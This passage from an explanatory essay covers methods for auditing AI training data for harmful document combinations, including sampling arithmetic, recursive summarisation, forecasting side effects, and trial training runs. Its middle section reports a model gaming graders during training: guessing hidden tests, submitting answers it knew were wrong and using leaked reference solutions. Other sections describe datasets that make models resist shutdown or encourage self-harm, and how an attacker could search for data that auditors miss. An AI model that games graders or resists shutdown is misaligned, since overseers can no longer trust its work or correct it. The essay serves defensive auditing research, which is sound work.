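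A program with 20 inputs and ten possible values for each has 10²⁰ combinations, but Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo estimate that about 20,000 tests could cover every combination of values for any four inputs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where much of this research took place, uses the term "interaction rule" for the pattern that failures tend to involve only a few variables. NIST's *Our Research Program* reports that the rule has held up across thousands of failure reports, with all or nearly all failures involving six variables or fewer.

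This is an empirical pattern, not a law. Kuhn and his co-authors emphasize that testers can never know in advance how many conditions must combine to cause a system's failures, and they call for studies of many more kinds of software. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* warns that covering every combination of up to six factors doesn't guarantee finding every defect. The method may also work less well for software whose behaviour depends on complex sequences of events. This is worrying for an auditor of training data, because training is a long sequence of updates whose order matters.

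### Does training data follow a similar rule?

Nobody has a comparable set of failure reports for training data. Only dozens of datasets with surprising side effects were known before Ye and colleagues built their collection. Their collection is much larger, but they scored each dataset as a whole, so the scores don't show how many documents it takes to produce a side effect. Researchers have applied combinatorial testing to deep learning, but the examples in *TestifAI* (2026) combine changes to a trained model's inputs, such as image distortions, rather than training documents.

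The closest evidence comes from image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain many times. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained 300,000 of them, each on a random half of a standard set of 50,000 images. Each run took about 17 seconds on one processor, but no one could retrain a large language model that many times. For each test image, they then fitted a formula that adds up a fixed weight for each training image present. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.99 with the average results of actual training.

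This suggests that most of what a classifier does with an image doesn't depend on interactions among training images. But Ilyas and colleagues predicted the classifier's margin, which measures how strongly it favours the correct label over the best alternative, rather than whether its answer was right. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) estimates how much such a formula leaves out. It splits the average squared margin into a constant, a part from single training images, and a part from interactions among two or more. For almost half of 1,000 test images, interactions contributed less than 10% of the total. That total includes the constant, so interactions could account for a larger share of the variation between training sets.

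The additive formula worked worst for images on which the classifier was undecided. An auditor should worry about these images most, because a small change in the training set can change the classifier's answer.

Training examples do interact. *ProxySPEX* (2025) describes groups of training images from different classes that help a classifier only in combination. Most methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data ignore such effects, since measuring each subset requires another training run. Heo and colleagues' method adds a term for every pair in a group, but none for larger combinations. It is not yet known whether pairs are enough for language models. Heidari and colleagues prove that a question resting on k separate facts needs a term of order k, which gives no reason to expect a universal limit of six.

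### Why accumulation breaks the analogy

The thousand answers about medicines fit the software rule badly. Each adds 0.03 points to the harm score, but they don't interact, so formally they are the easiest case. A covering array of strength 1 needs only two runs, one with all the documents and one with none, and comparing them would reveal the full 30-point rise.

But a tester who follows the software precedent and tries groups of six would find it hard to see any effect. Six answers together raise the score from 2% to 2.18%, and detecting that difference with even modest confidence would take nearly 50,000 responses from each model. Software tests usually pass or fail, so the right combination reveals the bug, but here a tester could try thousands of combinations that raise the score and dismiss every increase as noise.

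Random halves don't help much either. Each half contains about 500 of the thousand answers, so every model scores about 17%, typically within half a point. The auditor would see 94 nearly identical scores and couldn't tell that the documents were responsible without also having a model trained on none of them.

Thresholds cause a different problem. Suppose the model recommends dangerous doses only if its training set includes more than 500 of the thousand answers. Then removing any 499 answers from the full set leaves the model harmful, and training on any 500 of them alone doesn't make it harmful. The smallest harmful combination has 501 documents. Saunshi and colleagues analysed a similar case, in which a classifier recognizes an image only after training on enough closely related examples. They showed that the effect of removing a group of examples can exceed the sum of the effects of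 removing each one separately, by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's size.

They showed that in a smoother version of the same case, the effects add up exactly in log-odds, as in Aden-Ali and colleagues' account. With the sharp threshold, a random half of the documents would contain more than 500 of the answers nearly 50% of the time and reveal the harm, but a search for a few documents responsible for it would find none.

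## What can an auditor learn by reading samples of documents together?

Trial runs on parts of a collection are expensive, and the tester has to know which behaviour to test for. Reading costs less, and a reader may notice a problem that nobody thought to look for. But the reader can only catch a harmful combination if its documents are in the same sample and the reader recognises their combined effect.

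Financial auditors separate these two risks. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets standards for audits of US public companies. Its *AS 2315* distinguishes sampling risk, which falls as the sample grows, from "nonsampling risk", which covers everything else that can go wrong. For example, asking customers to confirm the debts on a company's books can't reveal unrecorded debts. According to an earlier version of the standard, an auditor who doesn't recognise a misstatement will miss it even after examining every item. For training documents, an auditor can calculate sampling risk with simple arithmetic, but needs experiments with real readers to measure nonsampling risk.

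### What a random sample contains

Suppose an auditor reads a random 1% of a large collection. Each document has a 1% chance of being in the sample, so the chance that a given pair is there together is about

0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000

For a given triple, the chance is one in a million. The auditor must read 71% of the collection to have an even chance of reading both clinic pages, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. A 95% chance requires reading 97.5%.

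Drawing fresh samples doesn't help much. It takes about 30,000 separate 1% samples to have a 95% chance that at least one contains the pair, which is 300 times the work of reading everything once. (Batches of the same size that cover every pair by design would need at least a third of that.)

Common patterns are much easier to find. If 5% of documents share a pattern, a sample of 100 will include at least one of them 99.4% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) and two or more 96% of the time. The second figure matters because a single example doesn't look like a pattern. Both figures hold whether the collection has a hundred thousand documents or a trillion.

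A harmful pair is also easier to find if each of its documents appears in many versions. If the collection has 100 versions of each clinic page, a 1% random sample includes at least one of each about 40% of the time. With 300 versions of each, it does so about 90% of the time. Random sampling is therefore a reasonable way to catch harmful combinations of common content, but it is almost useless when the harm depends on two particular pages.

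Reading documents together helps most in detecting accumulation. The thousand answers about medicines all recommend doses near the top of the safe range. If ordinary answers were spread evenly over that range, one in ten would fall in the top tenth, and the chance of five random answers all falling there would be 1 in 100,000. An auditor who reads five of these answers together therefore has good reason to be suspicious.

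But an auditor can notice the lean only if it is strong and they think to compare each dose with its safe range. It takes more than 16,000 flips to distinguish a coin that lands heads 51% of the time from a fair one with 90% reliability. No one would notice a lean that weak by reading a few hundred documents, but in Aden-Ali and colleagues' account of training, leans about as weak can still add up to a change in behaviour.

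### What it means to find nothing

Suppose an auditor reads 300 random documents and finds none that is harmful by itself. If a share p of the collection is harmful in this way, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the documents are harmful by themselves.

If a sample of n documents contains no cases of a problem, the 95% upper confidence limit on the problem's rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who might conclude that a complication never happens because they had not yet seen it.

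Even for single documents, the rule can leave room for many bad ones, since 1% of a million documents is 10,000. An estimate of the share of bad documents is no use for assessing combinations. Suppose one collection contains both clinic pages, another contains only the dosage list, and nothing else in either is harmful. The share of individually harmful documents is zero in both, and an auditor could confirm this by reading every page. Yet the harm score is 40% for the first and 3% for the second.

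The auditor could apply the rule to pairs instead. The 300 documents make 150 separate random pairs, and if none of them is harmful, the upper limit is 3/150, or 2% of all pairs. A million documents contain about 500 billion pairs, so up to 10 billion could still be harmful, and one may be enough to do damage. To lower the limit to one pair, the auditor would have to check 1.5 trillion random pairs, three times as many as there are.

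### Choosing documents that belong together

An auditor can improve these odds by reading related documents together. Suppose a million documents divide evenly into 1,000 topics, and the auditor has time to read 10,000 documents. Reading ten whole topics chosen at random gives a 1% chance of including both documents in a given pair from the same topic, which is 100 times the chance with a random sample of the same size. The chance is also 1% for a group of three or ten documents, as long as they all share a topic. If the auditor has a reason to choose a particular topic, such as medicines because wrong doses can kill, the sample will include every combination within that topic.

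Stratified sampling instead takes some documents from every group. Taking ten from each of the 1,000 topics again gives 10,000 documents. This guarantees that small topics appear in the sample, but it doesn't bring a given pair together any more often than simple random sampling does.

Stratified sampling is more useful against accumulation. If the thousand answers about medicines make up 0.1% of a large collection, a random sample of 100 documents has a less than 10% chance of containing any of them. A sample of 100 documents from the medicines topic would contain many of them, unless the topic has far more than a thousand documents.

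Every way of grouping documents also separates some that belong together. Grouping by source puts the pages of two honest clinics in different groups, and grouping by topic might put the dosage list under medicines and the style guide under writing advice. An auditor who then read every document in ten randomly chosen topics would be slightly less likely to see both the list and the guide than one who read a random sample of documents.

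Programs can also group texts by similarity, but the easiest documents to match are near-copies, which tend to be redundant. Two documents that complete each other are often quite different. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a related problem in records of AI agents' actions (agents are models that carry out tasks by using tools). Two agents that search for a function's definition in different software projects are doing the same thing, but grouping by raw text can separate their records because each is full of project-specific words. Having a model first summarise the purpose of each action, without the project's details, made misbehaviour easier to discover.

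An auditor of training data could try the same approach and group documents by what they teach. A summary such as "recommends a dose near the upper limit" would group the thousand answers even if each concerned a different medicine. The approach would group the clinic pages only if both summaries kept the detail about the unit.

An auditor can also follow up on unexplained references. The dosage list mentions "our standard unit" without defining it, so an auditor can search the collection for that phrase and find the style guide, whatever topic it is filed under. This one search replaces comparing the list with a million other documents. But the auditor has to notice the unexplained reference first, and many documents, such as the thousand answers, have none.

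### Summaries of summaries

Even a well-chosen group of documents can be too large to read at once. In recursive summarisation, a model summarises each document, then summarises batches of those summaries, and so on until the result is short enough for a person to read. If each batch contains 300 summaries, the first batch summary covers 300 documents, a summary of 300 batch summaries covers 90,000, and one more level covers 27 million.

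*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how Anthropic has used the method to look for misuse of a Claude feature that operates a computer. A request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the site or from a "click farm" that defrauds advertisers. A classifier that scores one request at a time can't easily tell these apart, but a report on hundreds of requests from one user may make the difference obvious.

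In their system, a model condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred. It then writes a report on a user's overall activity and cites representative interactions so a person can check its conclusions. The model is instructed to look for a list of known harms and for anything else that looks overtly harmful. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, a harm that wasn't on the list.

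Staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the interaction was harmful. Sumers and colleagues say the quality of the higher-level reports is harder to measure. Reviewers read each report first and checked the interactions behind it if they agreed that it pointed to a violation. This method works well for catching false alarms but poorly for finding what the reports omit.

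A summary can also be complete for one purpose but omit what another requires. "A clinic's dosage list for common medicines" is a fair summary of the first clinic page, but it omits the only detail that matters when the two clinic pages are combined. Suppose each summary or report keeps a minor detail 10% of the time. If the two pages start in different batches, a report on reports can include both details only if each was kept in the first summary and again in the first report. The chance of that is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, the same as the chance of finding both pages in a 1% random sample.

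Repeated patterns are much easier to detect from summaries. Even if only 10% of the summaries of answers that recommend a high dose mention that recommendation, a thousand such answers still produce about a hundred mentions.

Anthropic used recursive summarisation to review the training of Claude Opus 4.8. It sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the model's reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training encourages the attempts that score well. Tools powered by Claude Opus 4.7 summarised the transcripts and rated every summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Several researchers read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

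Most notably, the review found that Opus 4.8 mentioned graders, checkers and hidden tests more often than earlier models had. In about 0.1% of training episodes, it speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. Sometimes it chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch, and sometimes it gave an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong. In some cases, the model also recovered reference solutions that the training environment had accidentally left accessible. The review found no clear sign of deception unrelated to the task and no sign of coherent unexpected goals.

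By the rule of three, a reader needs about 3,000 random transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of something that occurs in 0.1% of them. People could not have read the whole sample. Anthropic reports that its entire alignment assessment, which included this review, used over a hundred hours of expert time. A hundred hours is 360,000 seconds, or roughly one second per transcript.

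The review shows that recursive summarisation can reveal a rare but recurring pattern. It is weaker evidence that the method can reveal harmful combinations, because each transcript containing the behaviour showed it openly, and a reader could have spotted it from that transcript alone. The transcripts also record what the model did during training, rather than documents that developers selected for it to learn from. Reviewing those input documents is harder because the reader has to predict what behaviour they might cause.

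### Do readers recognise what they see?

Ye and colleagues' collection of datasets with surprising side effects tests this kind of prediction. The datasets are small enough to read in full, so incomplete sampling can't explain a reader's failure to predict the side effect.

The collection has 6,575 datasets, each with about 150 questions and answers. Ye and colleagues searched automatically for data whose effect was hard to foresee. They fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, on each dataset and kept the dataset if the model then showed one of eight target behaviours more often than before. The behaviours include threatening the user, resisting shutdown, treating drink-driving as safe and answering as if it were the nineteenth century.

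One dataset begins with advice on thickening a beef stew, fixing a printer and moving into a new career. The model trained on it sometimes encouraged self-harm, though only 5 of 80 test answers showed any sign of this. Many effects in the collection are similarly small.

Ye and colleagues recruited 25 machine learning researchers to guess the side effects of 64 datasets. Each participant reviewed eight of the datasets, plus one with an obvious problem as an attention check, and chose from the eight behaviours each time. Four people failed the check, which left 21 participants and 168 guesses. Participants first saw ten examples from a dataset and could open the rest, which they did in 35% of trials. They spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each trial.

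Since the datasets often cause several behaviours, a guess counts as correct in the main results if it names any of them. Under a stricter scoring rule, the guess must name the behaviour that the dataset was meant to produce.

| Who guesses | Correct, any behaviour caused | Correct, intended behaviour only |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesser | 50% | 12.5% |
| Someone who always answers "resists shutdown" | at least 67% | 12.5% |
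| 21 researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model | 86% | 57% |

The researchers probably beat chance, but not by much. They scored 13 points above chance under the first scoring and 8 under the second, with 95% intervals about 14 points wide. They were more accurate when they felt more confident, so they had some sense of when they were guessing. They also did better on unnatural-looking data, scoring 22 points above chance on the least natural third of the datasets and 7 points above on the most natural third. An auditor who skims for anything odd will therefore do worst on the data that looks most like a normal training set.

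GPT-5.6 Sol clearly did better than the researchers, but its 86% under the looser scoring overstates how well it read the data. Of the 64 datasets, 43 made the model resist shutdown, whatever else they did. Someone who gave that answer every time without reading anything would be right at least 67% of the time, which also beats the researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol often gave the same answer when it missed the intended behaviour, which accounts for most of its extra credit under the looser scoring. The stricter figure of 57% is a better measure, and it is still more than four times the rate for random guessing.

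The comparison with people is a little unfair because the AI auditor read every example, while the researchers mostly read ten. A few minutes is also very little time to judge 150 answers, and a careful human auditor with a full day might do better.

Every dataset in the study had at least one side effect, so the readers only had to choose which, not decide whether there was one. Ye and colleagues left out a "none of the above" option for the AI auditors because the auditors had chosen it too often in an early experiment. A company reviewing a customer's data doesn't know in advance that something is wrong, so it also needs to know how often its auditors would raise a false alarm or approve a harmful dataset.

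### What the AI auditors missed

Ye and colleagues also gave every dataset in the collection to three versions of GPT-5.6. They told the models that the dataset caused one of the eight behaviours and that the signal might be subliminal. For 20% of the datasets, none of the three identified the intended behaviour. Three auditors guessing independently at random would all miss it about 67% of the time, so the models were extracting information from the data. The most expensive version did best on some types of dataset, and the cheaper versions did best on others.

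In a more realistic test, Claude Opus 4.8 read each dataset and listed up to four side effects without seeing the eight options. A second judge found a full match with the intended behaviour for only 19% of datasets and a partial match for 37%. For another 19%, none of the suggestions matched.

In some of these misses, the auditor correctly described a different side effect. Ye and colleagues examined this in 540 datasets from an extended release with 18 behaviours. All three auditors missed the intended behaviour in 44% of them. The figure fell to 28% when any behaviour the dataset caused counted as correct.

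The search favoured datasets whose side effects AI judges missed, which made the test unusually difficult. None of these figures therefore estimates how often auditors would miss a side effect in ordinary training data. But an attacker could run a similar search, so the figures are more informative about deliberate attacks than about accidents.

Nobody could predict a side effect by reading the data if it depended entirely on the quirks of one model. Ye and colleagues therefore trained five other models on the datasets. These models had between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, and two came from a different family. The effect appeared in all five for 72% of the datasets, and in the 14-billion-parameter model for 82%. The effect of Long and Paulo's random numbers was much more specific to one model.

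The effects that are hardest to predict also transfer less often to other models. When all three AI auditors had identified the behaviour, 84% of datasets affected all five other models, compared with 53% when none had. Some of the effects the auditors missed may depend on the particular model, in which case reading the data more carefully would not reveal them.

Ye and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary data raised some of the collection's behaviours above the original threshold. Some entries may therefore show what almost any fine-tuning does to a small model, and the same problem could inflate the transfer figures. The extended release is stricter and requires a dataset to raise the behaviour well beyond the level that ordinary data produces.

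When the researchers retrained the small model on the 540 datasets from that release, only 66% passed the stricter rule again, and 75% passed the original threshold. The failures were mostly datasets with weak effects. An auditor who sees nothing wrong with such a dataset may be right, because the next model trained on it might not show the effect.

All the datasets are also synthetic and tiny by commercial standards, and the tests covered only single replies. Language models did most of the scoring, so the results depend partly on which ones were used.

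### Forecasting side effects before training

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen and colleagues gave AI readers a task closer to a real auditor's. For a given model, dataset and type of failure, a forecaster had to estimate the probability that fine-tuning would clearly increase that failure. The benchmark has more than 5,000 of these questions, covering 17 models and 32 datasets. Because a developer needs predictions about a new model before training it, they tested forecasters on the five most capable models and on datasets held back from the earlier questions. The failure appeared in only about 22% of the test cases.

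AUROC measures how well each forecaster ranked the cases. It is the chance that a case where the failure appeared gets a higher forecast than a case where it didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The target model, predicting its own behaviour | 0.45 |
| Leading AI models, asked directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| An open model before training on the task | 0.55 |
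| The same model, trained on reasoning from its own better forecasts | 0.54 |
| The same model, trained on past outcomes | 0.68 |
| A system that combines four separate measurements | 0.80 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models that did poorly when asked directly. On a set of cases where half had the failure, it was right 48.8% of the time. Its success on Ye and colleagues' datasets came on a different task, in which it read a whole dataset and knew that one of eight effects was present. In this test, it saw only 100 of 1,000 examples and had to judge whether an effect would be large enough to count in a particular model.

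The best system, which Chen and colleagues call the decomposed forecaster, splits the problem into three steps. First, an AI auditor with tools for sampling and searching the dataset reads 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples and writes a short report on any corrupting patterns. Another reader then uses the report to score the data for each type of failure. Finally, a simple statistical formula, fitted to past training runs, combines four numbers: the score for the failure in question, the highest score for any failure, how often this failure has appeared in past runs, and how often the model already shows it.

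When GPT-5.6 Sol received the same four numbers and combined them itself, it ranked the cases almost as well, at 0.785. Most of the improvement in ranking therefore seems to come from having the right measurements. The formula turns those measurements into much more accurate probabilities, with an average squared error of 0.134, compared with 0.206 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Always predicting 22% would give an error of about 0.17.

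The decomposed forecaster was right 69.7% of the time on the balanced set, which is useful but not enough to approve a dataset. Suppose it is equally accurate on cases with and without the failure. Out of 100 ordinary cases, 22 have the failure, and it would catch about 15 of them. It would also raise about 24 false alarms among the other 78, so most of its warnings would be wrong. A developer could still use the warnings to choose datasets for a more expensive test, such as having an auditing agent question a model trained on the data.

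Reading the whole set also helped with judging single examples. Chen and colleagues mixed 500 harmless answers with 250 that flattered users about their business ideas and 250 coding answers that deliberately underperformed. An AI classifier identified the bad examples more accurately when it also had the forecaster's findings about the whole dataset. Without them, it had particular trouble spotting the deliberately weak code, which can look like an honest mistake to a reader who doesn't know that the dataset contains many similar examples.

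But these forecasts haven't been a real test of harmful combinations. In the datasets that Chen and colleagues built to cause a failure, at least one example in ten was flawed on its own, though some were subtle enough to pass a content monitor. A sample of 100 would almost certainly include several. The two clinic pages would be a much harder test. If they were among 1,000 examples and the auditor read 100 to 200 at random, the sample would include both only 1% to 4% of the time.

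## What can trial training runs reveal about a set of documents?

A trial run avoids the problem of sampling because the auditor trains a model on all the candidate documents and then tests what it does. The drawbacks are the cost of training and the need to test for the right behaviour.

### The procedure

The auditor first chooses the documents, such as a customer's fine-tuning set or a new source for pretraining, and then trains a model on them. Ideally, this is a copy of the model that will go into use, trained with the same settings. If that costs too much, the auditor has to use a smaller model. The auditor then asks the same questions of the trained model and a copy that wasn't trained on the documents, and compares their harm scores. Finally, the auditor repeats the training with new random seeds, which change the chance elements of training, such as the order of the documents.

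An auditor can sometimes learn more by comparing the trained model with a copy trained on the same number of ordinary documents than with an untouched copy. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on general-purpose questions and answers that had nothing to do with safety. Both models then complied with substantially more harmful requests. A customer's recipes might have the same effect, and a comparison with an untouched model can't show whether the recipes are worse than any other fine-tuning set.

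Pretraining is too expensive to repeat for every new source. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes trials that used smaller models and shorter runs. Half of the text in each trial came from the mixture in the previous large run and half from the new source, partly to spot undesirable interactions early. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) instead describes modifying selected documents in the training data and retraining from saved checkpoints, which are copies of a model from partway through training. In its case studies of factual knowledge and gender bias, existing methods of finding the relevant documents didn't fully explain the models' behaviour. An auditor who changes only the documents that look relevant may therefore leave much of the cause in place.

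### How many answers, and how many runs?

Suppose the untouched model gives a harmful answer 2% of the time and the trained model 7% of the time. The number of answers an auditor needs from each model to tell them apart is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. These are the usual error rates. Here the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0651) / 0.0025, or about 270 answers per model. Telling 3% from 2% takes about 3,800 answers per model, but fewer than 20 are enough to tell 40% from 2%.

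This covers only random variation in the answers. Training also varies randomly, and Fraser and colleagues measured that variation by repeating each run with five seeds. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model complied with 73% of harmful requests after training with one seed and 82% with another, with the same data and settings. An auditor who trained one model on each of two datasets could easily mistake such a gap for an effect of the documents.

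Asking more questions doesn't solve this, because it only measures the same two models more precisely. Let σ be the standard deviation of the harm score between runs. With m runs of each kind and n answers from each run, the variance of the difference between the two average scores is about

2σ²/m + [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(mn)

and a larger n shrinks only the second term. If σ is 3 percentage points, detecting a 5-point difference at the usual error rates takes about seven runs of each kind, however many answers the auditor collects. Detecting a difference half that size takes roughly four times as many runs.

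*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a 35-billion-parameter model varied more between seeds than with any change to the data or training recipe. It estimates that confirming its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per condition, and that confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. The amount of variation depended on the behaviour. All three seeds produced models that reasoned in Greek, as intended, but the share of answers missing a required final line ranged from 3% to 41%. An auditor therefore has to estimate the variation between seeds, σ, separately for each harm score.

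### The two-by-two design

Comparing a model trained on the documents with one that wasn't measures the documents' joint effect. To measure the interaction between two sources, A and B, the auditor needs runs with neither source, with A alone, with B alone, and with both. The auditor then enters the harm scores from these runs into the interaction formula, which gave 36 points for the clinic pages.

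The runs should all contain the same total number of documents. If the run with both sources is larger, a higher harm score could come from the additional training. If the auditor keeps the total fixed by halving each source in that run, the model trains on less of A when B is present. The auditor can avoid both problems by replacing any missing source with neutral documents.

An interaction is harder to measure than a simple difference because it combines the noise of four averages instead of two. If σ is again 3 points, detecting a 5-point interaction takes about 12 runs in each condition, or 48 in total, compared with 14 for a simple 5-point difference. The 36-point interaction between the clinic pages would be clear from one run in each condition, since its standard error would be about 6 points.

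Single runs can mislead when effects are smaller. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) describes a two-by-two experiment that varied training text and learning rate (the size of each training step). Three of the four conditions had only one complete run. Running one condition again with a different random seed changed its result by as much as the largest effect in the experiment, so the paper reports that effect as an unreplicated observation.

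Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) used the design in *Behavioral Couplings* to demonstrate a large interaction in language models. They wrote 1,000 documents about an invented character, Ducky, who explains science in the style of a playful rubber duck and also discourages human friendships. They trained a model on these documents mixed with ordinary web text, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the rubber-duck style. For comparison, they trained other copies on the documents alone or on the questions and answers alone.

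Two models, each tested with three invented characters, discouraged friendships in 23% to 93% of answers after both kinds of training, and in 0% after either kind alone or neither. The interaction was therefore between 23 and 93 percentage points. Each rate comes from 100 answers to ten questions, and the error bars cover only random variation in the answers, not differences between training runs. But an effect this large, in all six pairings of character and model, is very unlikely to be noise.

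This is much closer to a harmful version of the clinic pages than the experiments with number lists and paraphrases were, but here one of the two ingredients looks bad. The documents openly describe a character who discourages friendships or, in another case, an alien who studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity. A strict reviewer could reject them, although one who accepts fiction might not.

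### Sources, not single documents

A two-by-two test is practical for sources or topics but not for individual documents. Testing every pair among 20 sources takes 211 different training sets: one with none of the sources, 20 with one source and 190 with two. Testing every pair among 1,000 documents takes 500,501 training sets, before any repeats.

Single documents also have effects too small to measure. Each of the thousand answers about medicines adds 0.03 points to the harm score. With σ at 3 points, detecting that would take about 157,000 runs with the answer and as many without it. The whole group adds 30 points, which is obvious from one run with it and one without.

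In *A helps B while B hurts A*, Siboni and Rostami (2026) used types of exercise, such as definitions and multiple-choice questions, as their sources. They generated the exercises from one collection of texts, fine-tuned models on mixtures of the types, and measured accuracy on a type that the mixture left out. Seven sources allow 127 mixtures, and the study took 751 fine-tuning runs on six models.

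| Setting | Variation explained by adding up the sources' effects | With all 21 pairwise interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, neuroscience papers | 77% | 84% |
| Mistral-24B, neuroscience papers | 75% | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B, cancer abstracts | 56% | 52% |

Including the interactions improved predictions for new mixtures in the first two settings but made them worse in the third, probably because that setting had much less data and the additional terms fitted noise. Each run divided a fixed 6,000 examples equally among its sources, so some of the apparent interaction may reflect how many examples each source had. On Qwen3-32B, estimating the additive part from just 24 randomly chosen runs gave 96% of the improvement in prediction that the full set of runs gave. These results concern accuracy, and harmful behaviour may combine differently.

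Testing pairs isn't always enough. Hahm and colleagues added documents about another character, who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. They then fine-tuned the model only on the rubber-duck style, and it began to recommend whisky. Across three versions of the experiment, the third behaviour appeared in 64% to 100% of answers, although no document linked it to the fine-tuned behaviour. A two-by-two test on any two of the three sets of training material would probably have missed this effect.

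### Running only some of the combinations

Five sources of documents can each be included or left out, which gives 32 combinations. A fractional factorial design uses a balanced selection of these, so that each training run contributes to several comparisons. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) ran 16 of the 32 combinations of five changes to a small language model, with two seeds each. Those changes were to the model's design and training method, not to its data, but the same approach works for sources of documents.

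Testing only some of the combinations makes the results ambiguous, an ambiguity statisticians call aliasing. Sengupta's selection consists of all the combinations with an odd number of changes. Suppose an auditor uses the same selection for sources A to E, and the harm score is 40% if C, D and E are all present and 2% otherwise. Two of the 16 runs are then harmful, the one with only C, D and E and the one with all five sources. A and B are both absent from the first and both present in the second.

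| | Average harm score over four runs |
|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 11.5% |
| A only | 2% |
| B only | 2% |
| Both A and B | 11.5% |

The usual formula gives an interaction of 11.5 − 2 − 2 + 11.5 = 19 points between A and B, even though neither has any effect. Repeating the 16 runs would give the same answer more precisely. To resolve the ambiguity, the auditor has to run a missing combination, such as C, D and E with A but not B. Noticing that both harmful runs contain C, D and E would also help, but such patterns are harder to see when scores are noisy and several effects overlap.

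Repeating runs with different seeds still matters for estimating noise. With one seed, Sengupta had as many unknown effects as runs and had to infer the noise from the spread of the effects. That estimate was about six times the variation later found across repeated runs, so it had obscured several consistent effects. The large gains were mostly additive, and the largest single effect was about eight times the largest interaction. Sengupta measured how well the models predicted ordinary text, which varies much less between runs than harm scores often do.

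### Group testing and its blind spot

When a trial run on a whole collection reveals harm, the obvious way to find the cause is to test smaller groups. Dorfman (1943), in *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations*, worked out the arithmetic of group testing for a US programme that screened military draftees for syphilis. A laboratory could mix blood samples from several men and test the mixture. A negative result clears the whole group, so the laboratory tests each man separately only after a positive result.

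If a share p of the men are infected and each group has n members, the expected number of tests per man is

1/n + 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At an infection rate of 1%, the best group size is 11, which cuts the number of tests by 80%. The saving shrinks as infection becomes more common, and at a rate of 30% it is only 1%.

Pooled testing works because one infected sample makes the whole mixture test positive, even when heavily diluted, while a mixture of uninfected samples never tests positive. If one document in eight is harmful by itself, say document 7, an auditor can find it quickly in the same way. The auditor trains one model on documents 1 to 4 and another on 5 to 8, then keeps splitting whichever half produces a harmful model.

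But suppose documents 2 and 7 are harmful only together. A model trained on documents 1 to 4 is harmless, and so is a model trained on documents 5 to 8. Group testing therefore clears all eight, even though the full set is harmful. The union argument applies to groups just as it does to single documents.

The thousand answers about medicines cause a different failure, because a group of 11 raises the harm score by only 0.33 points and every group would appear clean. Harmless documents can also hide a harmful one, for example when many pages state the correct dose.

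### Removing documents a few at a time

Delta debugging can find parts of a program's input that cause a failure only in combination. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, developed it to find which part of an input makes a program crash. The algorithm starts by testing halves, as group testing does. If both halves pass, it divides the input into smaller pieces and tests what remains after removing each piece in turn. Removing a small piece leaves most of the input in place, so the parts that cause the failure together are more likely to stay together.

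In the case of documents 2 and 7, the important trial runs are these:

| Documents in the trial run | Result | What the auditor does next |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | harmless | tests the other half |
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | harmless | divides the eight into pairs |
| 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | harmless | puts 1 and 2 back |
| 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 | harmful | discards 3 and 4 |
| 1, 2, 7, 8 | harmful | discards 5 and 6 |
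| 2, 7, 8 | harmful | discards 1 |
| 2, 8 | harmless | puts 7 back |
| 2, 7 | harmful | discards 8 |

The full algorithm also tests the small pieces alone, such as 1 and 2, which brings the total to 16 runs. The eight additional runs all use subsets of sets that have already tested harmless. Skipping them is risky because it assumes that a subset of a harmless set is harmless, and the subsets Aden-Ali and colleagues selected produced behaviour that the full dataset didn't.

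At the end, removing either document makes the harm disappear. Zeller calls this property "1-minimality" in *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, a preprint version of the paper, and the algorithm guarantees nothing more. A smaller harmful set could still exist if finding it required removing two or more documents at once. The algorithm also returns only one cause. If two copies of a dosage list contain the same dangerous error, it keeps one and discards the other, so the auditor has to remove the copy it kept and search again to find the other.

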